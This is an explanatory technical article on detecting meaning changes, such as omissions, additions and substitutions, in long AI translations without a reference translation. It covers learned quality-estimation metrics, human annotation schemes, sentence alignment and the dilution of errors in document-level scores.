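# Detecting meaning changes in long AI translations without a reference translation

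## What meaning drift is and what a detector has to work with

Meaning drift is any difference in meaning between a source text and its translation, whether it occurs in a single sentence or builds up over a whole document. A translation might omit a clause, change a figure or add a detail that isn't in the source. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a good deal of machine translation. Their output usually reads smoothly, but it can still contain these errors.

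One way to look for drift is to compare the machine translation with a reference, a translation people already trust. Most documents have no reference, so a drift detector must use only the source and the translation to determine whether the meaning changed and where. This is part of a wider task that researchers call quality estimation (QE), which means predicting translation quality without a reference.

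Suppose a medical report contains a sentence that means "The trial enrolled 240 patients," and the English translation reads "The trial enrolled 240 patients at six hospitals." The grammar is fine and the patient count is correct, but the original report never mentions hospitals. This is a factual insertion, a short, fluent addition that states a checkable fact absent from the source. The practical question is how reliably automatic methods catch errors this small and well written, as opposed to clumsy language.

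Fluent errors have done harm. According to The Times of Israel's *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (2017), officers relied on an automatic translation that turned a construction worker's "good morning" into "hurt them". A police spokeswoman confirmed that officers arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and released him shortly afterwards. Replacing the whole message is a much cruder error than adding three words about hospitals. But "hurt them" is a well-formed phrase, and if the output had been gibberish, somebody would presumably have asked for the original to be checked.

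### Kinds of drift

Huidrom and Belz (2023) reviewed the existing lists of meaning errors in machine-generated text and found almost complete agreement on the top-level categories: content is omitted, added, or replaced with other content. In the trial example, "The trial enrolled patients" is an omission, "at six hospitals" is an addition, and "420 patients" is a substitution. Substitution is a broad category that includes a wrong name, a lost "not", and reversed roles, as when the doctor refuses the patient in the source but the patient refuses the doctor in the translation.

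LLMs still make all of these errors. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) had four flagship models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, translate 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali in May 2026. They then examined the outputs furthest from three published human translations. The major errors were mainly omissions, wrong doctrinal terms, actions credited to the wrong person, additions and reversed negations. Pali is an unusually hard source language, and the models ran with reasoning off or at its minimum. The error rates therefore will not carry over to a German business report, though the same types of error may well appear there.

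Long translations can also be inconsistent across sentences. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Picinini and Castilho, 2025) gives an example from a travel review of the Great Wall of China. Brazilian Portuguese has different words for an interior wall, a wall around a property and a defensive wall, and one system used all three for the same structure. A check that takes one sentence at a time can easily miss this inconsistency.

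Fluency errors, such as bad grammar, odd punctuation and the wrong level of formality, are faults in the writing itself, so a reader can find them without the original. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) describes adequacy as a relation between two texts, because it means preserving the source's meaning, which even a perfectly fluent sentence can completely fail to do.

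### Additions that belong there

Extra words in a translation are not always errors, because translators often spell out what the source's first readers would have known. Translation scholars call this explicitation. Han, Boyd-Graber and Carpuat (2023), in *Bridging Background Knowledge Gaps in Translation with Automatic Explicitation*, collected examples from Wikipedia: French "la Sambre" becomes "the Sambre river", and Dominique de Villepin becomes "the former French Prime Minister Dominique de Villepin". To find such cases, they searched near names in the English text for words with no counterpart in the source. The invented detail "at six hospitals" has no counterpart in the source either, so it looks like a helpful explanation. The difference is whether the source, its context or its readers' common knowledge supports the extra words.

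People also disagree about what counts as explicitation. Han and colleagues had three professional translators judge each of 924 candidates. At least one translator accepted 420 of them as explicitation, but a majority accepted only 227. Explicitation was also rare in this material, at 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the sentence pairs they started from. This suggests that a detector could treat unsupported additions as suspect by default and seldom be wrong because of explicitation. However, a human translator writing for foreign readers might explain far more.

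Sometimes the target language forces a translation to add information. English can leave a doctor's sex unspecified where a language with grammatical gender often cannot, and Gain and colleagues argue that every choice compatible with the source is then equally adequate. They are stricter when the target language can preserve the ambiguity. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could be either man's. A translation that makes it Mohan's adds information if an equally natural wording would have left this open.

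A translation's difference from human versions is, on its own, poor evidence of error. Metzger and colleagues use "drift" more narrowly than "meaning drift", to mean the distance between a translation and the average of the three human versions after a model has turned each text into a list of numbers. Among outputs 1.5 to 2 times as far from that average as the human translations typically were, about 80 per cent were valid alternatives and 7.9 per cent contained a major error. Beyond three times the human distance, 51.6 per cent contained a major error.

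### What a reader can notice

A reader who has only the English version of the trial report cannot tell that anything is wrong, because trials take place at hospitals, six is a plausible number, and the sentence fits its paragraph. Picinini and Castilho found real errors of this sort when four professional translators marked up Portuguese translations, first without the English source and a week later with it. A mountain ridge that was "steep" in English had become "incredible", and a sentence telling eBay users that they need an account to bid was missing.

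Yet the same study contains the best evidence that such errors are rare. Picinini and Castilho judged that 325 of the 333 reported errors, or 98 per cent, were detectable from the Portuguese alone. I would not rely on that figure for current systems. It comes from 124 sentences that two commercial services translated in February 2024, and it excludes errors that nobody noticed. Many of the reported errors were also easy to see, such as a website's "guest" becoming a hotel guest. As systems stop making visible mistakes, errors like "steep" becoming "incredible" should make up a larger share of those that remain.

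Ordinary users do worse than professionals. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington short Spanish messages with English translations, some of them faulty. Visitors who knew no Spanish did not rate the faulty translations lower, even when the English was awkward. Those who knew some Spanish noticed the fluency errors but missed the errors in meaning. Only the small group with high proficiency noticed both.

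Showing readers the source text doesn't always help either. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people a source text beside either an easy-to-read translation or one that kept more of the original content. People rated the more faithful version higher for simple stories, but ratings did not differ reliably for difficult literary and philosophical prose. The participants were giving an overall impression rather than looking for errors, but most long translations get little more scrutiny than that.

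### Without a reference, but not without the source

Reference-free evaluation compares a translation with its source instead of with a trusted translation. Source-free evaluation sounds similar but means nearly the opposite. It does not use the source, and usually compares the output with a reference, as older word-overlap scores such as BLEU do. A drift detector has to be reference-free because no reference exists, but it still needs the source, which is the only evidence that the six hospitals were invented.

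A metric can take the source as input and still make little use of it. Gain and colleagues tested this on COMET, a widely used learned metric that, in the version they tested, takes the source, translation and reference together. They kept a good translation fixed and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated one. For German to English, the average score fell from 0.890 to 0.846 with the wrong source and to 0.428 with the wrong reference. Across all the language pairs they tried, the wrong reference lowered the score by more than ten times as much on average as the wrong source. This isn't direct evidence about metrics built to run without a reference, but it is a reason to check whether any detector's score depends on the source or mostly on how good the English looks.

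### From two texts to a flag

Detectors for long documents differ a great deal inside, but they share four steps:

1. Pair the texts. The software cuts source and translation into segments, anything from a sentence to a paragraph, and matches each piece of translation with the source text it should correspond to.
2. Compare each pair. Depending on the method, this yields a quality score, a list of unmatched words, a yes-or-no verdict or a set of error spans, meaning the exact stretches of text that look wrong.
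3. Combine the results into something that describes the document, such as an average, the lowest score or a count of errors.
4. Raise a flag when the result crosses a threshold.

A detector can miss the hospitals at any of these steps. Bad pairing may match the sentence with the wrong part of the source, and a weak comparison may give the extra phrase no weight. Combining the segment scores can hide the error less obviously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report has 200 segments that each score 0.90, and that the insertion lowers one of them to 0.60. The average falls from 0.90 to 0.8985, a change too small to notice. This weakening of one error's effect as more correct text enters the score is called dilution. The minimum falls to 0.60, but a single odd but harmless segment could lower it just as much.

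WMT (2026), the annual Conference on Machine Translation, set three tasks on long, multi-sentence segments: marking error spans and their severity, predicting a quality score, and deciding whether a segment is free of errors. Entrants could choose whether to use a reference translation.

### How people mark the errors

Researchers need human labels to check whether a detector is right. The most detailed labeling scheme in common use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators highlight each error, categorize it and grade its severity. Its accuracy categories include addition, omission and mistranslation. According to a draft on the mailing lists of the W3C, the web standards body, accuracy can be assessed only by comparing the translation with its source. Machine translation researchers mostly follow the version in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), in which annotators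 see the surrounding document. This version omits the "critical" severity found in many MQM schemes because what counts as critical depends on how the translation will be used. An invented hospital count in a regulatory filing is therefore graded "major", as is an outright grammatical error.

A common formula scores the marks by subtracting 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. The trial sentence would score −5. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Error Span Annotation* that this does not adjust for length. A segment with two major errors scores −10, and the same segment pasted in twice scores −20, though the translation is no worse.

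Their alternative, Error Span Annotation (ESA), drops the categories. Annotators mark spans in the translation as minor or major errors, use a special tag for anything missing, and then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) revised the scheme so that annotators see several translations of the same document side by side and score in steps of five, with a description for each range. WMT took its 2026 gold standard from this version. It is quicker and cheaper than MQM, but a span marked "major" may be an invented fact or a badly mistranslated verb. Unless somebody sorts the spans afterwards, good results on such data do not show how well a detector finds additions. Agreement between annotators is also a problem.

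### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a translated report has 100 segments, ten of which contain drift. A detector flags twelve segments, and eight of those contain drift. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of segments with drift that the detector flags, here 8 out of 10, or 0.80. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.73 here. It is low whenever either precision or recall is low. Accuracy would be a bad guide, since a detector that never flags anything would be right on 90 of the 100 segments.

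A detector can have a recall of 0.80 and still miss every error of one type. If a translation has eight clumsy mistranslations and two factual insertions, a detector that flags all the mistranslations and neither insertion has an overall recall of 0.80 but a recall of zero on insertions.

Researchers often test a detector on one kind of error by adding that error to copies of good translations. In this contrastive test, they check whether the detector scores each damaged copy lower than the original. If it does so for 45 of 50 pairs, its contrastive accuracy is 0.90, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing. The test is easier than real use, where the detector has no correct copy for comparison. Suppose the correct sentence about 240 patients scores 0.86 and the version with the hospitals scores 0.85. The detector passes the test on this pair. But if correct sentences elsewhere in the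 report score anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95, no threshold will separate the damaged sentence from the correct ones.

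## Learned quality scores

A score such as 0.86 for the sentence about the 240 patients usually comes from a neural network trained to predict the ratings people gave earlier translations. The CometKiwi, MetricX and xCOMET families of networks work without a reference. Their best-known versions date from 2022 to 2024. Newer versions have improved on them, but the basic design has changed little.

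### From two texts to one number

The simplest learned score to follow is *CometKiwi*, which the translation company Unbabel and the Lisbon engineering school IST jointly entered in WMT 2022. The software splits both texts into tokens (words or pieces of words) and joins them into one sequence: a start marker, the translation, a separator, the source and an end marker. A multilingual encoder, a network pretrained on text in many languages, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The encoder processes both texts together, so the vector for "hospitals" can depend on every word of the source.

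Each of the encoder's many layers produces its own set of vectors, and CometKiwi combines these sets in a weighted average. A small network then computes a quality score from only the averaged vector at the start marker, so that vector has to summarize the whole pair. A second small network labels each word of the translation OK or BAD.

For the score, training minimizes the squared difference between the prediction ŷ and the human rating y, averaged over N examples:

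L(score) = (1/N) × Σ (ŷ − y)²

The word labels add a cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two.

MetricX, from Google, is also trained with squared error, but its input and pooling differ. Since 2024, one model has scored translations with or without a reference, and its QE mode leaves the reference out of the input. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) rebuilt MetricX on Gemma 3, an open LLM with 12 billion parameters. They turned the LLM into an encoder that averages the token vectors (mean pooling) and passes the result to a layer that outputs the score. The input names both languages and ends with "MQM" or "ESA" to specify the kind of human score to predict.

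xCOMET is an encoder too. It predicts a score and also a severity for each token, which gives it error spans.

All the older models have short input limits. CometKiwi takes 512 tokens for source and translation combined, according to *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues, 2025). *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) puts the limit at 512 for the COMET family, which includes xCOMET, and 1,024 for the MetricX of the time. Gemma 3 accepts up to 128,000 tokens, so MetricX-25 can in principle take a whole chapter. However, it may not score a chapter as a person would, because nearly all the MQM ratings in its training data are for single sentences. Only the English–German data from 2023 has paragraphs.

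### What the ratings teach

MetricX-25 is trained in two stages. The first uses direct assessment (DA) scores, overall ratings from 0 to 100 that raters, mostly non-experts, gave to WMT translations between 2015 and 2023. The scores cover nearly 50 language pairs. The second stage mixes DA scores with MQM scores, which come from professional translators but exist for only a few language pairs.

Both kinds of rating combine accuracy with fluency. MQM penalizes the invented hospitals and a major grammatical error equally, so the score a model has to predict doesn't show which error lowered it. A DA rating is even less specific, since the rater may have disliked the meaning, the style or both.

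Rare errors have little influence on this kind of training. Suppose a model cannot yet distinguish correct, fluent sentences from fluent sentences with an invented detail. If 2 in 100 sentences in this combined group contain an invented detail, and each of those carries a five-point penalty, the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average penalty, 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points, for every sentence in the group. The model can reduce the loss further by learning to detect invented details, but it can often reduce the loss more by getting better at common errors.

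The insertion, "at six hospitals", is also only three words long. In a 100-word paragraph, the other 97 words still match the source, and mean pooling gives the vectors of the inserted words about 3 per cent of the weight. Their influence can be larger, because the encoder can carry information about the mismatch into the vectors of other words, but it has to learn to do so from ratings that seldom depend on such mismatches.

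Google adds synthetic examples of translation errors that are scarce in the WMT data, including overtranslation, undertranslation, and fluent text unrelated to the source. These examples address the right problem, but they are a small share of the training data, and an unrelated sentence is much easier to recognize than one extra phrase. Only tests with planted insertions can show how well the training carries over to small additions.

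Training data for longer texts can add another weakness by teaching the model to dilute errors. Haq, Osuji and colleagues (2025), in *Long-context Reference-based MT Quality Estimation*, joined neighboring segments and gave each pair the average of the two human scores, weighted by length. If one segment scores 90 and an equally long one scores 50, the pair's target score is 70. Average correlation with human scores rose from 0.41 for the ordinary COMET model to 0.74, but the test data used the same averaging. Their models use a reference, but the same training target would have the same effect without one.

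### How far the score moves

In measurements on real translations, these models reacted more to adequacy than to fluency. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) took WMT translations from 2023 and 2024 and split each human MQM score into adequacy errors and fluency errors. It then compared translations of the same source that had equal fluency scores but different adequacy scores, and measured how much each metric changed per point of difference. It did the reverse for fluency. Because the metrics use different scales, it also normalized the results by how much each score typically varies among translations of one source.

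| Score | Sensitivity to adequacy | Sensitivity to fluency |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.415 | 0.071 |
| CometKiwi XXL | 0.489 | 0.122 |
| MetricX-24, QE mode | 0.503 | 0.139 |
| Total human MQM score | 0.882 | 0.353 |

CometKiwi is almost six times as sensitive to adequacy as to fluency, compared with about 2.5 times for the human score. But it is less than half as sensitive to adequacy as the human score is.

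The unnormalized figures are more useful for judging a threshold. CometKiwi's score fell by an average of 0.007 per adequacy point, so the expected drop for a major error is about 0.035 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. For the XXL version, it is about 0.085. Neither drop would stand out against the hypothetical spread of 0.75 to 0.95 given earlier for correct sentences. These averages cover all adequacy errors, including gross mistranslations, and a short, plausible insertion may well lower the score less.

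A metric may perform well partly without using the source. Shayegh and colleagues trained a model, FluencyX, on the translation alone. When one translation system was better than another in both adequacy and fluency, FluencyX ranked the two correctly 84 per cent of the time, the same rate as CometKiwi. In about 30 per cent of comparisons, the more adequate system was the less fluent one. CometKiwi ranked the more adequate system higher in 72 per cent of these cases, and FluencyX in 22 per cent. This shows that CometKiwi does use the source, but a good result on an ordinary benchmark is weak evidence that a metric uses it.

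Metric rankings can also depend on the translation systems used in the test. In *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) weighted some systems more heavily to emphasize differences in adequacy or fluency. This changed which versions of MetricX and xCOMET came out best on Chinese–English data from 2023, but hardly changed the order on English–German data from 2024. They also criticize the artificial systems that the 2025 study built by regrouping real translations, because such systems vary too little from segment to segment. That objection doesn't affect the sensitivity figures, which compare individual translations.

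Larger and newer models agree more closely with people overall. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reports gains of up to 10 points of rank correlation over the 2022 model. For MetricX-25, Juraska and colleagues measured how often the metric and the human scores agree on which of two translations is better, or that they tie. Without a reference, agreement on the WMT 2024 data rose from 52.6 per cent with MetricX-24 to 55.0 with MetricX-25 for English–German, and from 53.0 to 57.2 for Japanese–Chinese. A version trained to use references reached 55.7 and 58.2, so the newest model does only slightly worse on average without one. None of these figures measures the detection of additions separately, so a model could gain several points without getting any better at finding them.

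### Marking the words

Marking error spans avoids some of these problems, because three wrong words can be flagged even if the segment's overall score stays high. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2024) produces both a score and error spans. For the trial sentence, it would ideally give a slightly lower score and label "at six hospitals" as a "major" error.

xCOMET misses most of the errors that experts mark. For *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), professional linguists annotated 600 English–Russian translations, with three experts working independently on each. The largest model, xCOMET-XXL, found 18.3 per cent of the errors they marked, and 36.4 per cent of its own marks matched an expert's, for an F1 of 24.3. One expert checked against the others reached an F1 of 45.5, so a perfect score was not realistic. On severe errors, xCOMET-XXL's recall was 33.5 per cent,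 about half the experts' 65.3 per cent. The best LLM-based evaluators in the study matched the experts on F1.

Juraska and colleagues introduced Google's GemSpanEval alongside MetricX-25. It generates the errors as text instead of labeling each token. They fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on MQM annotations to list each error's exact wording, severity and category. If the wording occurs more than once in the segment, the model adds neighboring words until the span is unique. About a fifth of error spans need this, mostly punctuation and short common words. The model can also quote source text that the translation omits, although the WMT task did not count omissions.

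GemSpanEval's main advantage over xCOMET-XXL is that it depends less on references. Juraska and colleagues compared the models by character-level F1, giving partial credit when a model marked the right span but the wrong severity. On Japanese–Chinese, xCOMET-XXL scored 24.9 with a reference and 14.3 without one, whereas GemSpanEval scored 25.3 and 24.7. With references, both averaged about 20 across three language pairs. Gemma 3 without fine-tuning scored higher than both on Japanese–Chinese, at 28.4. Juraska and colleagues suggest that the task depends heavily on how particular annotators mark errors. If so, training on one year's annotations may not help with the next year's.

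Character-based scoring is also a poor measure of how well small insertions are detected. Missing the 16 characters of "at six hospitals" lowers the score far less than missing a clumsy clause of 80 characters.

### When the score has already chosen the translation

Many translation systems use these metrics to choose their output. In QE reranking, also called QE decoding, the system generates a pool of candidate translations and keeps the one with the highest QE score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that needs a reference. It scores each candidate using the other candidates as references, and keeps the one with the best average score.

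Using a metric to choose the highest-scoring candidate translation makes that metric less useful for detecting meaning changes in the chosen translation. A candidate's score can be written as s = q + e, where q is its true quality and e is the metric's error. Choosing the highest s favors both good translations and those the metric overrates. If the metric penalizes an invented detail too lightly, candidates with that detail are more likely to be chosen than they should be. The winner was chosen for its high score, so running the same metric again adds almost no information.

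Kovacs and colleagues tested how much this matters by generating 128 candidates per source segment with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google LLM, and selecting among them with various metrics. For comparison, they used greedy decoding, which takes the most likely next token at each step and involves no metric. Raters marked MQM errors in the translations of 400 source segments for each of six language pairs, and the same rater judged every version of a segment.

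Selecting translations with MetricX's QE mode lowered its own average score from 1.16 to 0.35 across the full test set (lower is better). Scores on other metrics also improved, with reference-based MetricX falling from 1.58 to 0.90 and xCOMET-XXL rising from 82.3 to 84.4. But human raters found no general improvement from selection with any single metric, and for English to Malayalam they rated the MetricX-QE choices significantly worse than greedy decoding. Using a different neural metric for the final check may therefore not catch bad choices, since related metrics share many of the same mistakes.

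Accuracy declined most. In Chinese to English, selection by MetricX-QE raised the average penalty for accuracy errors from 3.03 to 3.39 in news, from 1.23 to 2.20 in user reviews and from 1.38 to 2.46 in manuals. These subsets are small, and the penalty fell for English–German user reviews. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that selection used to help mainly by improving fluency and style, and that modern LLMs leave little room for improvement in either.

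One of their examples is very close to a factual insertion. In the Chinese source, a seller says that an order hasn't shipped yet and can ship in the afternoon. MBR decoding with either MetricX or xCOMET-XXL picked an English version in which the seller doesn't "have it in stock yet". The rater deducted ten points for accuracy. xCOMET-XXL scored this version 1.000 and the accurate greedy version 0.999. CometKiwi XXL, which played no part in the selection, scored them 0.70 and 0.83 respectively. So a metric that the translation system did not use can still catch an error, though not reliably.

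LLM judges can show the same effect. In a Chinese–English experiment in *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), selecting translations with either of two LLM judges raised that judge's scores but lowered the scores from every dedicated translation metric.

Reinforcement learning moves the selection into training. The system produces translations, a metric supplies the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Users see only one translation and can't tell that a metric shaped it. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that some entrants had optimized their systems for the metrics behind the automatic ranking, and that some had used its LLM judge as a reward. This is one reason WMT's official ranking relies on human evaluation.

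In the human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues, choosing the candidate translation with the best average rank across a varied set of metrics gave significantly better translations than greedy decoding. But if a system uses every available metric to choose its output, none is left to check that output independently.

The same selection method works on whole documents, at least by automatic measures. Mrozinski and colleagues generated up to 32 translations of each English or Japanese text and used several QE metrics to choose among them. Using CometKiwi to choose among 32 candidates from ALMA-7B, a small translation LLM, raised the average score on BLEURT, a reference-based metric, from 47.8 to 52.5. Scoring the whole document at once worked better than averaging sentence scores, partly because document translations don't always keep the source's sentence breaks. Gains were smaller on longer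 texts. With 32 candidates, a version of CometKiwi that scores overlapping or adjacent windows raised BLEURT by 5.1 points on average, but by 2.3 on texts of 512 to 1,024 source tokens.

No human raters checked these results. They also differ from those of Kovacs and colleagues, where selection by CometKiwi XXL slightly lowered BLEURT. The most likely reason is that the translators here were weaker. One of them, NLLB, often hallucinated until it reached the length limit, and even a crude score can reject such a candidate. With a stronger translator, the 32 candidates may all be fluent and mostly correct, and they may differ in a detail like the six hospitals, which has only a weak effect on CometKiwi's score.

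## Fitting a long document into a detector

A 60-page report far exceeds CometKiwi's 512-token limit, so software has to cut the source and translation into pieces and match them before CometKiwi can score them. Matching is easy when a system translates one sentence at a time, because each output belongs to a known source sentence. But an LLM that receives the whole report can merge, split, move or drop sentences. The tenth sentence of the translation may then correspond to the twelfth sentence of the source, and a detector that pairs sentences by number would compare unrelated text from there on.

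### Matching the sentences

Sentence alignment solves most of this problem. The software splits both texts into sentences, and a multilingual model turns each sentence, and each short run of neighboring sentences, into a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, whatever their language. An aligner such as Vecalign then looks for the path through the two documents with the lowest total penalty. Each step on the path pairs one or more source sentences with one or more translated sentences, and its penalty is higher when their vectors are further apart. Dynamic programming keeps the search manageable by building the best path to each point from the best paths to earlier points.

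CometKiwi can do the matching too. Given eight source sentences and seven translated ones, the software in Luo, Guo and colleagues (2025), *HW-TSC's submissions to the WMT 2025 Segment-level quality score prediction Task*, uses it to score all 56 possible pairs and picks the path through them with the highest total. CometKiwi also supplies the quality score, so if it overrates a wrong pair during matching, that score is unlikely to reveal the mistake. QE reranking has the same problem.

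Both methods align sentences in order, so if a translation moves a sentence to another paragraph, the aligner can't pair it with its source. The sentence then looks like an omission in one place and an addition in another.

### Sentences with no partner

An aligner also has to be able to leave a sentence unmatched. Otherwise it attaches an invented sentence to a genuine neighbor, and only the quality score for the combined pair can reveal the error. In *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores reflect such mismatches by deleting one or two sentences from one side of WMT 2024 passages and scoring what remained with MetricX-24. The scores showed only limited sensitivity to the mismatch, even though the passages fitted within the model's input limit.

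Wang and colleagues' own scheme, SEGALE (short for segment, align, evaluate), lets Vecalign skip a sentence, which they call a null alignment, for a fixed penalty called the skip cost. If the skip cost is too high, the aligner pairs unrelated sentences, and if it is too low, the aligner skips sentences that do have a translation. The right value varies from document to document, so SEGALE starts high and lowers the skip cost in small steps. When the share of skipped sentences jumps or the alignment costs of the remaining pairs become suspiciously low, it stops and returns to the previous value.

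An existing metric then scores the matched pairs. Each null alignment gets the metric's worst possible score (0 for COMET, 25 for MetricX), and the document's score is the average over all matched pairs and null alignments. SEGALE also reports the share of null alignments.

To test the scheme, Wang and colleagues removed 10 per cent of the sentences at random. When the sentences were removed from the source, making the translation seem to contain additions, SEGALE reported 11.2 per cent null alignments. When they were removed from the translation, it reported only 5.8 per cent, presumably because it merged many of the leftover source sentences into neighboring pairs. For unaltered translations it reported 0.7 per cent, where the true figure was zero. These are averages, and a correct total doesn't prove that the aligner skipped the right sentences.

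SEGALE's document scores agreed with human scores about as well as scores based on the correct alignment did. But for the damaged documents, some of this agreement is built in. Sentences without a partner had no human ratings, so Wang and colleagues gave each one a "human" penalty of 25, the same penalty that SEGALE applies with MetricX.

SEGALE could catch a whole invented sentence, such as "Six hospitals took part." It helps much less when the translation only adds "at six hospitals" to a sentence about the 240 patients, because that sentence still clearly matches one in the source. Finding the added phrase requires comparing the two matched sentences, for example by checking word-level coverage.

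Older models often left out or invented whole sentences when translating long texts, which was a serious problem. Wang and colleagues had seven open-weight LLMs from 2024 translate a Chinese novel in chunks of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Most got sharply worse at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, with many more null alignments (sentences with no counterpart in the other text), and one model started summarizing instead of translating. Newer models do better, at least on shorter texts. In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout translated extracts from 203 Wikipedia articles. The extracts averaged about 30 sentences, and quality declined only negligibly toward the end.

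### Adding context

Scoring each sentence pair on its own can produce false alarms. Suppose the source mentions six hospitals in one sentence and the patients in the next, and the translator moves the hospitals into the sentence about the patients. The hospitals look invented if the detector compares only that pair. Checking pronouns can also require the preceding sentence, because the "it" in "Where is it?" becomes "er" in German if it refers to a hat and "sie" if it refers to a lamp.

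*Embarrassingly Easy Document-Level MT Metrics* (Vernikos, Thompson and Mathur, 2022) introduces Doc-COMET, which feeds the encoder each sentence together with the two before it. It then discards the vectors of the earlier sentences and scores only the current one. The reference-free version does this for both the source and the translation. On a test of choosing among three German pronouns for "it", adding context raised the share of correct choices from 48.4 to 74.2 per cent. Agreement with human rankings of translation systems improved in four of six comparisons but fell in the two Chinese–English ones.

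This design largely avoids dilution within the segment, since only the current sentence's vectors are used in the score. However, the translation-side context may contain errors. If an earlier translated sentence already includes the invented hospitals, a second mention of them fits that context, and only the source context can reveal the error.

A sliding window is simpler and works with any metric. *SLIDE* (Raunak, Post and Kocmi, 2023) joins w consecutive sentences, scores them as a single text, moves forward by s sentences (the stride) and repeats. The document's score is the average of the window scores. With windows of six sentences and a stride of six, CometKiwi correctly picked the better of two translation systems in 84.3 per cent of comparisons, up from 77.0 per cent without context. Overlapping the windows made no consistent difference.

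This is a good result for comparing systems across a whole test set, but a drift detector has to check the whole of each document. By default, SLIDE drops any sentences left over at the end of a document. With a window and stride of six, it would ignore the last five sentences of an 11-sentence document. The encoder also cuts off any text in a window that exceeds its input limit. This affected 6.2 per cent of English–German windows and 19.5 per cent of Chinese–English ones at six sentences, rising to 38.3 and 64.1 per cent at ten.

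The translations in that test were also from 2022. On the newer translations that Marmonier and colleagues studied, CometKiwi's scores matched a reference-based quality score less closely for DeepSeek-R1, the strongest translator (rank correlation 0.33), than for OPUS-MT, one of the weakest (0.53).

LLMs can check a long document without cutting it up. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes such a check on 500 machine-translated documents that were too long for standard metrics. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each read a whole document and rated its meaning, fluency and completeness from 1 to 5. These ratings can show that a system generally translates well, but a five-point scale is too coarse to register one invented phrase in a long document, and averaging over 500 documents would hide any effect the phrase had on the score.

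### Averages, minimums and flags

Dilution gets worse as the number of segments grows. If n segments score s₁ to sₙ, the document mean is

S = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ

If one segment's score falls by δ, the mean over n segments falls by δ/n. In a report of 400 segments, a drop of 0.10 in one segment lowers the mean by 0.00025.

Whether this is noticeable depends on how much the scores of correct translations vary. The earlier hypothetical range of 0.75 to 0.95 roughly fits a normal distribution with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.04. If the segments' scores vary independently, the mean of 400 correct segments will still vary by about 0.04/√400, or 0.002, from one report to another, which is eight times the effect of the insertion.

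Overlapping windows don't help. A sentence in the middle of the document appears in w windows, but if an error in it lowers each window's score by only δ/w, the total loss is still δ. Averaging then divides that loss by the number of windows, which is nearly the number of sentences.

Taking the minimum segment score avoids the averaging, but this score falls as a document gets longer, even if the translation is correct. With the same invented distribution, the lowest score would typically be about 0.79 among ten correct segments and about 0.73 among 400. Suppose the insertion lowers the score of the sentence about the trial from 0.85 to 0.75. That would probably be the lowest score in a ten-sentence summary, but not in the full report. Scoring windows of three sentences makes the error even harder to detect, because a drop of 0.10 in one sentence may become a drop of about 0.03 in the window's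 score.

Counting the segments below a threshold has the same weakness. With a threshold of 0.76, about five of the 400 correct segments would fall below it by chance, and the insertion would raise the count to six, which is too close to five to indicate an error. But the list of flagged segments is useful, since a person can check six sentences against the source in a few minutes.

The list wouldn't always include the insertion, because some sentences score well above average to begin with. In this example, a drop of 0.10 would push a randomly chosen sentence below the threshold about 60 per cent of the time. Measurements by Shayegh and colleagues imply that a major error lowers CometKiwi's score by only 0.035 on average, which would reduce the chance to about 8 per cent.

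SEGALE's share of null alignments has the same limitation. One invented sentence in 400 is 0.25 per cent, less than the 0.7 per cent that SEGALE reported for unaltered translations. To find that sentence, a user needs the list of unmatched sentences rather than the percentage.

### Window size and planted errors

In *MetaDocEval*, Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) measured how window size affects the errors that metrics detect. They made damaged copies of translations from English into French, Spanish and German by Gemini 1.5 Pro and the weaker Aya 23. Each metric scored windows of 1, 3, 6 or 9 sentences, moving one sentence at a time, and the document's score was the average across windows. The main measure was contrastive accuracy, for which guessing gives 50 per cent.

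Some of the changes were structural. Dahan and colleagues removed, repeated or shuffled about a fifth of the sentences in each document. In other copies, they split sentences at a comma between two independent clauses. Splitting them this way keeps the meaning, so an ideal metric would not systematically penalize it.

GPT-4o-mini made the other changes, which were lexical. It mixed up past tenses, replaced repeated words with synonyms or swapped conjunctions for near-equivalents. These changes were meant to make the document less coherent while leaving each sentence acceptable by itself. In a manual check of the French versions this usually worked, but only 54 per cent of the tense changes to Aya 23's translations left an acceptable sentence. A planned test on the gender of pronouns had too few examples to use.

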